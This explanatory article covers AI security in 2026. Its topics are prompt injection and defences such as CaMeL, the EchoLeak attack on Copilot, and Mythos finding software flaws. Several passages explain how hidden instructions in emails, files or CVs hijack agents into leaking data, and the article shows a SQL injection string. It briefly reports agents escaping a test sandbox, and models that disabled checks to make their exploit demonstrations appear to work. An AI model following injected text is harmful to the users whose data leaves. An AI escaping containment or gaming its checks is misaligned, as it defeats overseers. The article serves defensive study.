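Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the AI tool was the only new element. The other steps were familiar and involved a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," he said. Companies have spent years asking what attackers could do with AI, but Segal thinks few have asked what attackers could do with the AI tools that companies already use.

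The Bybit theft supports the first part of this, since it also began with a developer downloading a malicious project and continued with stolen credentials. Segal's list shows that the attackers could have succeeded without their own AI, though they may have used some. It is harder to judge how new the hijacked tool was, because the published accounts do not explain what it could do or how the attackers used it. If they only used the engineer's login, an older program for managing staff computers might have worked as well. If they hid instructions in text that the tool read, they exploited a weakness specific to language models. In either case, the tool would have been less useful to them if it had access to fewer computers. Binance says it has rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

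### Testing the repairs

No proof can establish what a signer wants, but a company can write rules that most unwanted payments would break and have a machine enforce them. Each of the usual proposals removes the need to trust someone, but adds or leaves a need to trust someone else.

| Repair | Whom the company no longer has to trust | Whom or what it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A separate device that displays what it signs | The website and the signer's laptop | The maker of the device, and signers to read and understand each transaction |
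| A delay before large payments | Signers to notice a problem before they sign | Someone to inspect waiting payments by independent means, and a working way to cancel them |
| A spending limit | Signers and staff, for any sum above the limit | Whoever can change the limit |
| Disposable machines for outside code | Staff to recognise a fake employer | Staff to use those machines every time |

A separate display would have helped Bybit only if the signers could understand it. Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler contract that can only make transfers, so a device can show the amount and the recipient in plain words. That contract would also have had no delegatecall to exploit. Neither change would have protected Binance's hot wallets if no person was checking the payments.

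With a one-day delay, someone at Bybit could have decoded the waiting transaction and seen that it would change the wallet's rules. But if they had checked it on Safe's website, they would probably have seen the routine transfer again. Binance can't make every customer wait a day, but it could delay unusually large payments. It would also need a tested way to cancel them, which it did not have for some of the authorisations in October.

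A limit of $100 million an hour, for example, would have kept Binance's losses over those four hours to about $400 million if it had covered every way of moving money. Suspending withdrawals didn't stop every kind of transfer, so a limit in the same place might have failed too. At Bybit, a limit on the amount would not have blocked the malicious transaction, because its amount was zero. The contract would also have had to delay any change to its rules.

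Engineers could prove that a contract enforces such a limit, because the limit can be stated precisely as a property of the code. The proof would not rule out thefts below the limit, and fake recruiters would next target the people allowed to raise it.

Segal recommends running unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. This would probably have contained the coding assignment, but it would not have helped with the Homebrew download in June, because the engineer wanted that program on the work computer. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down without getting in the way of their work.

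### Who pays for the weakness

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in 2001 that systems often fail because the people who could protect them don't suffer the losses when they fail. One of his examples was fraud at cash machines. American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was wrong, while British banks could usually leave the customer with the loss. The British banks grew careless and suffered more fraud, even though they spent more on security.

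The Bybit theft fits this fairly well. Safe was in the best position to protect its developer's laptop and its website, but the stolen money was Bybit's. Bybit could also have reduced the risk by choosing a simpler contract.

Binance is a less obvious example because it had promised to cover all losses, which gave it a strong reason to protect its wallets. It had already stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. But the company that ran the search advertisement and the site that carried the recruiter's messages had much less to lose.

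Employees can also have a private reason not to help. Someone who suspects that a job interview was fake cannot report it without admitting that they used a company laptop to look for another job. Segal does not claim that this happened at Binance, but suggests that companies should promise in advance not to punish anyone who makes such a report.

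## Prompt injection: language models that cannot separate data from instructions

Whoever hijacked Binance's AI tool may have hidden instructions in text that the tool read, although the published accounts do not say so. The programmer Simon Willison named this kind of attack *prompt injection* in 2022 because it resembles SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely, but their method does not work for language models.

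### A gap for the data

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up their orders by surname. The program joins some fixed text to whatever the visitor types, so for Lovelace the database receives:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Lovelace'
```

A visitor who types `x' OR 'a'='a` instead produces:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
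```

The quotation mark after the x ends the surname, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the database returns every customer's orders.

The cure is a *parameterised query*. The program first sends the command with a gap in it:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?
```

The database works out the structure of the command before it reads the surname, which arrives separately. It now treats the malicious text as a surname, searches for a customer with that name, and finds none. This works for every input, so nobody has to recognise the malicious ones.

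### One sequence of tokens

A language model has no such gap. It processes text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. If $s$ is the developer's instructions, $u$ the user's request and $d$ a document, the model joins all three into one sequence and computes

$$\Pr[\text{next token}\mid s,u,d]$$

The developer can put markers around the document and train the model to ignore instructions between them. But the markers are tokens too, and their effect depends on billions of learned weights. SQL's grammar determines which part of a query is a command. Nobody has written down an equivalent rule for a language model, so nobody can prove that it will treat every possible document as data.

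In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a comparison of the two attacks by David C, one of its technical directors. It gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate adds hidden text to their CV instructing the model to approve it for interview, and the model may comply. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

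David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using permissions the attacker lacks. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they should assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and limit the damage in advance.

Many developers have tried instead to stop malicious text from influencing the model. But *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past twelve popular defences by adapting to them, raising their success rate from almost zero to over 90%. Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that even a filter that stops 99% of attacks is inadequate, because an attacker only has to find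 the other 1%. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that let an outsider extract an organisation's confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, by sending one email. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), on 11 June. The advisory describes the flaw as "Ai command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

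*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an attacker could use an email to steal internal data through Copilot. To answer an employee's question, Copilot searches the emails and files that the employee can read and adds relevant passages to the model's prompt. The attacker sends the employee an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks about a confidential project, Copilot may retrieve the attacker's email along with the internal documents. The model follows the instructions, and its answer triggers a request that sends some of the internal data to the attacker. The employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything.

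Text from an outsider determined what Copilot did with internal files, and internal data then left the organisation, so two boundaries failed. Microsoft had safeguards at both. A classifier looked for injected instructions in incoming text, and other controls limited the links an answer could contain and the sites it could contact, but the researchers got past all of them. They obtained data from the victim's organisation in their demonstration, but Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

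Encryption and signatures would not have helped. The email could have arrived over an encrypted connection with a valid signature, because the attacker really did send it. The mail system had identified the email as coming from outside the organisation, but nothing enforced that distinction once the text was in the prompt.

ChatGPT's Deep Research feature had a similar weakness. In June 2025 researchers reported that a crafted email could make it search a user's Gmail inbox and send out what it found. The feature sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so security software at the user's company might not have detected it. OpenAI fixed the problem in early August, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* gives no evidence of any real victims.

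A simple rule would have prevented EchoLeak by lowering a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Baibhav Bista proposed this rule in an exchange with Willison that David C quotes. Under it, Copilot would have lost access to internal files as soon as it read an outsider's email, but it also could not have answered a question that needed both the email and the files. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by eleven researchers who accept this kind of trade-off. Their designs deliberately prevent an *agent*, a model that acts through software tools, from solving arbitrary tasks.

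### How CaMeL handles an email

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich tried to keep more of the agent's usefulness. Their 2025 system, CaMeL, lets a model read untrusted text but uses ordinary software to control what happens next. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use a *privileged* model that plans actions and a *quarantined* model that reads untrusted text and has no tools.

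Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. An attacker sent that email. It gives Bob's address as bob@attacker.example and contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox there. The privileged model sees the user's request but not the email, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
message = get_last_email()
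address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", message)
send_email(address, "Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

CaMeL's *interpreter*, which is an ordinary program, then carries out these steps:

1. It runs the first line, stores the email as `message`, and attaches a tag recording where the text came from. The privileged model never sees the text.
2. It passes the email to the quarantined model. Even if that model follows the attacker's instruction, it can't forward anything because it has no tools. The interpreter accepts only an email address as an answer.
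3. It stores bob@attacker.example as `address`. Because this value came from `message`, it gets the same tag.
4. Before running the last line, it checks the policy for sending email, which might require a recipient whom the user already trusts. The address came from an untrusted email and is not in the user's contacts, so the interpreter refuses to send the reminder or asks the user to approve it.

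Willison's original proposal had no equivalent of the last step. Under it, the attacker could not have taken the inbox, but would have received the reminder, or a confidential document if the user had asked the assistant to send one to Bob. CaMeL's tags can also list who may read a value, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, so a policy can stop a private document from going to anyone not on its list.

The design has much in common with a parameterised query. If $u$ is the user's request and $d$ is all the untrusted data that the agent reads, the aim is that

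$$\text{actions}(u,d)\subseteq\text{steps}(\text{plan}(u))\quad\text{for every }d$$

The data can fill gaps in the plan and determine which of its branches to take, but it cannot add a step, even if the attack fools the quarantined model. But a gap in a plan can be more dangerous than one in a database query, because the value in it may determine who receives money or documents, so CaMeL also needs policies.

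### Results and cost

AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection, gives an agent simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. It measures how often the agent completes the user's task and how often it carries out the attacker's. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compare results for the model GPT-4o:

| | No defence | CaMeL |
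|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no attack | 83.0% | 53.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 57.7% | 0% |

The CaMeL figures are the published ones, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce them. Under attack, CaMeL completed slightly more tasks than an agent with no defence, but it completed far fewer when there was no attacker. It also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

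A 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo is weak evidence of security by itself. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also reached 0% with a simple filter, a second model that removes suspicious instructions from tool outputs, while the agent still completed 74.1% of ordinary tasks. They concluded that the attacks in such tests were too weak. CaMeL's design is a better reason to trust it, because the design should also work against attacks nobody has tried, provided that the interpreter and policies are correct.

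Later tests found a larger drop in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%), compared with 59 for SecureClaw. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports a 67% completion rate for CaMeL. The two CaMeL rates come from different versions of the test and probably from different models.

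Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies switched on and off. Using GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7% of ordinary tasks without the policies and 37.5% with them. A strict policy blocks some tasks that users want done, such as paying a bill that arrived as a file, because they require the agent to act on untrusted data.

The policies had fewer attacks to stop than one might expect. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack into two groups. In 97, the attacker wanted an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, such as a payment when the user had only asked for a summary of recent transactions. In the other 47, the plan could already contain the kind of action the attacker wanted. Across two models, five attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs with the policies off, and none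 succeeded in 588 with them on.

Two of those five attacks should have been impossible under a fixed plan. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could run any tool the file named, so the file's contents could again determine what the agent did. The policies may be more worth their drawbacks than these figures suggest, because the attacks in AgentDojo were not designed to exploit agents whose policies are off. A real attacker would concentrate on tasks where the plan already includes a payment or an email.

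### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL trusts the user's request completely. If an attacker persuades a user to paste in a malicious request, the privileged model will plan how to carry it out. The user can also delegate a decision to an untrusted document. Garby and colleagues built their own agent, and attacks on it succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. A record of where the data came from cannot show which payment the user wanted. CaMeL's designers recorded a similar attack and considered it outside their threat model.

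The quarantined model can also return a false answer that satisfies every rule. An attacker might make it leave a warning out of a summary, or add a sentence advising the reader to forward the file to an outside address. CaMeL controls what its tools do with the text, but not what a person does after reading it. Tallam and Miller suggest checking the agent's answers with another model, though an attacker might manipulate that model too.

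Someone must also write a policy for every tool and keep it up to date. If the policy is to ask the user, frequent requests may lead people to approve everything without reading. As at Bybit, a request for approval protects the user only if it shows what will happen. Tallam and Miller would allow low-risk actions automatically and reserve the strictest checks for irreversible ones such as payments.

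Side channels are another gap. If a program fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number, the site's owner can learn the number by counting the visits, even though the page's address contains nothing secret. A program can also reveal a secret by stopping with an error, or taking longer to finish, only when the secret has a certain value.

Garby and colleagues also found leaks in the interpreter itself. To see how one kind arises, imagine a program that is not allowed to reveal a bank balance:

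1. It sets a variable called `rich` to "yes".
2. If the balance is below $10,000, it changes `rich` to "no".
3. If `rich` is still "yes", it sends an email.

The interpreter should have marked `rich` as secret, but it did so only when the program changed the variable. If the balance is at least $10,000, the second step changes nothing, so `rich` stays unmarked and the email goes out, which reveals that the balance is at least that high. An attacker can't write the plan, and would need the privileged model to produce code that triggers this error. A proof about the interpreter would expose this kind of error, but CaMeL had no such proof.

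LLMbda, the small programming language that Garby and colleagues designed for agents, does have one, checked in Lean. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two sets of inputs that differ only in their secret parts. Roughly, the theorem says that for any public result $o$,

$$\Pr[o\mid x]=\Pr[o\mid x']$$

so an observer who sees only public results learns nothing about the secrets. The theorem does not count what someone could learn from whether the program finishes. It applies to every program in the language, including code that a model writes while the agent is running.

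The proof treats the model as a source of random text with unknown probabilities, so it does not assume the model is honest or competent. It shows that the ordinary software around the model never lets secrets affect public results. This does not require proving anything about the network's weights, which is a separate and harder problem. Even a theorem about the network would not let the agent determine whether a request for payment in a file was genuine.

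With GPT-5.2, the new agent completed 75% of the ordinary banking tasks, twice the rate of CaMeL with policies on. This was partly because the privileged model could mark certain untrusted values as acceptable before receiving any of them. With two other models, removing this permission reduced task completion but also blocked the file-payment attack.

### Secure agents in an insecure combination

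Companies increasingly build systems in which one agent assigns work to others. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that such a system can be insecure even when every agent in it uses CaMeL. In the paper's example, one agent coordinated the work, one searched a database and one sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack.

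An attacker had put an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both treated this text as untrusted, and it did not affect their plans. But the coordinator then included the summary, which contained the attacker's instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, and the messaging agent's user was the coordinator. The messaging agent's privileged model therefore planned both a Slack message to Julie and an email to the attacker.

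The researchers had configured no policies. A policy based on source tags would probably not have helped, because the outside address lost its tag when the coordinator put it into the request. Each agent met its own security condition, as the two halves of WPA2 did, but nobody had shown that these conditions were enough to make the whole system secure. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that, under mild assumptions, this problem affects any system where one agent passes requests to another and at least one tool returns untrusted data.

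Their repair sends instructions and untrusted data between agents separately, with the tags still attached. The second agent's privileged model sees only the instructions, much as a parameterised query keeps data separate from the command. On a new test with several agents, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with the repair. Agents completed fewer tasks with the repair, but the drop was modest for the strongest models.

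Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen often cannot plan every click in advance, because they don't know what the screen will show. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents, and the adapted system uses 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. An attacker who cannot change the plan can still display something misleading on the screen. Adding a check by other models increased token use to 6.57 times that of an undefended agent, and one of the attacks still succeeded.

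### The state of defences in late 2026

AI companies have made their models much harder to fool. In December 2025, OpenAI updated the agent in its Atlas browser after its automated tests uncovered a new class of attacks. The update included a model trained against such attacks. But OpenAI said that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

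Around the same time, Anthropic tested its browser agent against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each scenario. With Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% succeeded with improved safeguards. In 2026, the attack success rate against its successor, Opus 5, was 0% across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On a broader test from the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic later called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an outside test of prompt injection.

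This is a large improvement, but the true rate may not be zero. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a result of 0% would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Real attackers choose whatever works best, so their success rate could be higher.

Users have trouble comparing companies' resistance to prompt injection because the companies publish different results. In mid-2026 VentureBeat found that Anthropic published results for four kinds of agent and showed how the attack success rate rose with more attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on one kind of agent, and Google published no prompt injection results. At a conference in June, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved,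 OWASP Researcher Warns*).

In November, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude scored almost perfectly on the older tests. Fewer than 1% of a set of attacks from Gray Swan's public competition succeeded. But the researchers suspected that a model might resist these attacks because it recognised a harmful request, and might still follow a harmless instruction from an outsider. So they designed 100 scenarios in which the attacker wants an action that is unrelated to the user's task and usually harmless. In one, the user books a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make the agent add an entry to a health tracker.

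Even the most robust models tested failed against the strongest automated attacker. Every target showed less resistance as the attacking model became more capable. The researchers had switched off Gemini's external safeguards, so the results apply to the models and not to Google's finished products. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, showed very little resistance. These findings are compatible with Anthropic's low rates for harmful attacks, but they support the NCSC's view that the models have not learned to reliably separate instructions from data.

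There is less evidence about how well rules outside the model resist attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, another system that checks an agent's actions against rules. Standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and an adaptive attack 2.6%. But the researchers tried only one handmade adaptive attack on one weak model, and acknowledged that its low success rate may be due to a poor attack.

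A model that looks for harmful requests might also allow harmless actions that add up to a harmful one. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they can amount to ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. In the tutoring example, a CaMeL agent's plan would not include encrypting files or updating a health tracker, so a more capable attacker would gain nothing from a more persuasive instruction.

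## Claude Mythos and the search for software flaws

The models that attackers can fool with a hidden instruction are also good at finding mistakes in ordinary code. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the HAWK attack, but did not release it to the public because it could help attackers. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 partners that build or run important software access to the model, so that they could fix flaws in that software before attackers had a similar tool.

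Many of the flaws in SSH servers, routers and cryptographic libraries were ordinary programming errors that nobody had noticed for years. If AI can find such errors and people can fix them, software could become much safer without any proofs. But attackers can use AI to search the same code, and they don't have to fix anything.

### Candidates, confirmed flaws and patches

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software in about a month. Most of the details are private. Anthropic also scans open-source software and publishes a running count of what Mythos and its other models have found there (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a *candidate* as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that nobody has checked yet. Six outside security companies try to reproduce the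 candidates, starting with the most serious.

| | Number on 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Checked by an outside company | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The companies confirmed 94% of the candidates they checked, but they had not checked the other 31,590. Those may include a higher share of false alarms, because the companies did not choose their sample at random. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Only 1,862 reports came from the checked group, so thousands of confirmed flaws had probably not been reported yet.

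In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reports and 97 patches. Since then, the share of reported flaws with a patch has doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number without one has tripled from about 1,500 to 4,458.

"Confirmed" also means less than it may seem to, because Anthropic counts a bug as real even if the maintainers consider it harmless and never intend to fix it. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, accepted six as low-severity flaws and had not yet decided on nine. That service leaves the checking to maintainers. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, also found only 217 flaws marked as fixed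 in Anthropic's detailed ledger, about a third of the number in the headline count. Anthropic itself calls patches a more reliable measure than confirmations.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Publishing the details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, so Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding. Once Anthropic reveals the finding, anyone can use the hash to check that it hasn't been changed, but the hash can't show that the finding is a real flaw.

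Several of the flaws that Anthropic has published are in cryptographic code. wolfSSL, the library whose ML-KEM check skipped 32 bytes, had a bug that let an attacker forge certificates, the signed statements that browsers use to verify a website's identity. An attacker could have used a forged certificate to impersonate a bank. Another wolfSSL function decrypted ChaCha20-Poly1305 messages without checking the authentication tag. The proofs for that scheme assume that the receiver rejects bad tags, so the proven protection against tampering did not extend to users of this function.

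### What Epoch AI thought was new

After finding a flaw, an attacker must still write an *exploit*, which uses the flaw to make the system do something it should not, such as run the attacker's program. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the AI research group Epoch AI, considers finding flaws and writing exploits separately.

Mythos Preview was clearly better at writing exploits than earlier models. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure this skill, and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. A successor that Anthropic released in June was only modestly better.

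The evidence on Mythos's ability to find flaws was mixed. At 21 large organisations, the number of published high- and critical-severity flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much computing. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. When Mythos scanned curl, which its developers had already checked with several AI tools, it found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than the earlier tools.

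Epoch AI thinks Mythos's main advantages in this area are fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity, partly because it can test a suspected flaw by writing an exploit. Weaker models have done this badly. *AI meets Cryptography 2*, by the security company zkSecurity, describes asking models to prove their findings with a working attack. Often the attack worked only because the model had disabled a check or replaced part of the program. Examining these attacks took longer than assessing the original reports.

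### What the models missed

One of the flaws Mythos found was in epoll, a part of the Linux kernel that lets a program watch many files and network connections at once. The flaw was a *race condition*, an error that appears only when two operations overlap in a particular way. A single change to epoll in 2023 had introduced two such errors in about 2,500 lines of code. Mythos examined these lines but missed the second error, which the researcher Jaeyoung Chung later found and named Bad Epoll.

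According to Notebookcheck's *Bad Epoll*, two parts of the kernel can clean up the same object at the same time, so one can free the memory while the other is still writing to it. If the kernel has already given that memory to something else, the write changes the wrong data. The overlap must fall within a gap of about six machine instructions. Chung's exploit widens the gap and keeps trying. It gave an ordinary user full control of the test machines about 99% of the time. A patch is available, and Notebookcheck reported no sign of attacks.

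Chung suggested two possible reasons why Mythos missed it. The gap is so short that the sequence of events is hard to imagine, even when looking at the code. Fixing the first flaw, which Mythos had found, may also have helped to hide the second, because after the fix the second usually no longer set off the tool that detects memory errors while the kernel runs.

Models can also miss a flaw that lies between two parts of a program. zkSecurity ran several ordinary AI scans on OpenVM, software that runs a program and produces a cryptographic proof of the result, and found nothing exploitable. zkSecurity's specialised tool then searched for more than nine and a half hours and found a critical bug in a library that OpenVM programs use to check signatures and proofs.

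The library needs to know whether a value $f$ meets a certain condition, which is expensive to test directly. So the prover supplies two extra values, $c$ and $u$, and the program tests whether

$$f\cdot u=c^{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is a fixed number. A published theorem shows that this test works if $u$ comes from a particular smaller set of values. The code never checked that. A dishonest prover could choose $c=1$ and $u=1/f$, which makes both sides equal to 1 for every $f$, and so pass off a false signature as genuine. The fix was three comparisons.

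zkSecurity explains that in such a program two modules can each be provably secure and still be insecure together, as the two parts of WPA2 were. A model that examines each module alone will not notice. The company sells the tool that found the bug, and it had compared it with models weaker than Mythos, so this does not show that a general model would still fail.

### Whether defenders can find every flaw

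Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gives the most optimistic account. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, meaning that a malicious web page could exploit them, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). Mozilla made 423 security fixes that month, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025.

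In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argues that attackers have benefited from flaws that skilled people can find but automatic tools can't. An attacker can pay experts to spend months looking for one such flaw, but a defender can't afford to have experts read all the code. Mythos has found every kind of flaw that Mozilla's human researchers find, and a top human researcher could have found every flaw it found. Holley writes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all.

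Finding them all is a demanding standard. Suppose that a program has 1,000 flaws and that a scan has a 99% chance of finding each one. On average, 10 will remain. If finding one flaw is independent of finding any other, the probability that none remains is

$$0.99^{1000}\approx0.00004,$$

or about 0.004%. For an even chance of finding everything, the scan would need to find each flaw with a probability of about 99.93%.

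Repeating the scan may not find the remaining flaws, because Bad Epoll suggests that the misses are not independent. Flaws that are hard to imagine and leave no trace when the program runs will probably be hard to find the second time too. If a second scan had an independent 99% chance of finding each of the ten remaining flaws, it would leave an average of 0.1, with a 90% chance that none remained. But if the model misses the same ten every time, more scans won't find them.

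The flaws found in curl fit either view. Mythos found only one in the spring, which suggests that earlier tools had already found nearly everything such models could find. Anthropic's newer service then found at least six more, though all had low severity and some may have been in new code.

An attacker who uses the same model will probably miss the same ten flaws, which supports Holley's argument. An attacker with a better model or more patience may not. With an independent 10% chance of finding each, the attacker has a 65% chance of finding at least one:

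$$1-0.9^{10}\approx0.65$$

The Firefox browser runs each website in a *sandbox*, which limits what the code that displays pages can do, so an attacker usually needs one flaw in that code and another in the sandbox. If five of the ten remaining flaws are in the display code and five are in the sandbox, the probability falls to $(1-0.9^5)^2$, or about 17%.

Extra layers of protection help less when something beneath them is faulty. Chung says that code inside the Chrome browser's sandbox can trigger Bad Epoll, so an attacker could use the kernel flaw to get around the sandbox. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that was supposed to isolate them.

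### Slow patches and new code

Catalin Cimpanu, who writes a security newsletter, doubts that volunteers can keep up. *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes maintainers sorting through so many AI-written reports that patches may start to arrive later. Some programmes that pay for bug reports have shut down or banned AI-written reports. Cimpanu also quotes a reader's objection that if patching is now the bottleneck, as Anthropic says, "we're becoming less secure".

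Anthropic partly agrees. It says serious flaws found by Mythos take two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly. It expects AI to make software far safer eventually but considers the period before that dangerous. Anthropic has usually given maintainers 90 days to fix flaws before it publishes the details. From January 2027, it plans to give them 30 days for serious flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

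Even a quick patch can create a risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. In May the developers of Drupal, a system for running websites, patched a serious flaw, and attacks began two days later. AI that writes exploits quickly could shorten this delay, so Epoch AI expects that users will need to install patches much faster. Many devices never receive patches, as the Broadcom flaw in home routers showed.

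VulnCheck argues that Anthropic has exaggerated the danger. It traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two. But we would also expect a low number if defenders found these flaws first. Anthropic's ledger also marks more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, which VulnCheck attributes to other people finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. This is more worrying, because it suggests that attackers could find them too.

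Holley's claim that defects are finite holds only if programmers add new ones more slowly than they remove old ones. In May, npm, a library of reusable JavaScript code, was gaining nearly 100,000 new packages a month, and AI agents seem to have helped write almost a third of them. Few people will ever use most of these packages, but some may end up in important software. Holley acknowledges in a footnote that AI could make programs too complicated for people to understand, and that the difficulty of finding flaws might then grow as fast as models' ability to find them.

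Evidence so far suggests that AI is narrowing the gap for organisations that control their own code and can deliver updates automatically. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws within weeks, and Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. In software that depends on volunteers, or on owners who rarely install updates, AI has found flaws faster than people have removed them.

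### AI-written proofs of ordinary code

Searching a program for flaws can't show that none remain, but a proof can rule out a whole class of them. For example, an attempt to prove that OpenVM's library accepts only genuine signatures would have failed at the missing check.

AI is making such proofs easier to produce, but early results for production code were modest. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes translating cryptographic Rust code into Lean, writing theorems about it and using AI models to look for proofs. The main example is a function of about a dozen lines that calculates how far to shrink some data in one round of a proof system. It returns the smallest of three numbers: a fixed maximum, the distance to the final size, and the distance to the next point where new data arrives. If the current size is 10, the final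 size is 4, the maximum is 3 and new data arrives at size 8, the function returns 2.

Klaus and colleagues stated six theorems about this function. An AI prover called Aleph proved two of them in February 2026, and the other four were still unproven when the team wrote its report in May. One proved theorem is that the function's result never exceeds the maximum. The other is that the result never exceeds the distance to the final size, but as written it covers only rounds in which no new data is due.

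Klaus and colleagues give no figure for the cost in money or hours, but they list what people still had to do:

- They wrote every specification and chose what to assume about code outside the program.
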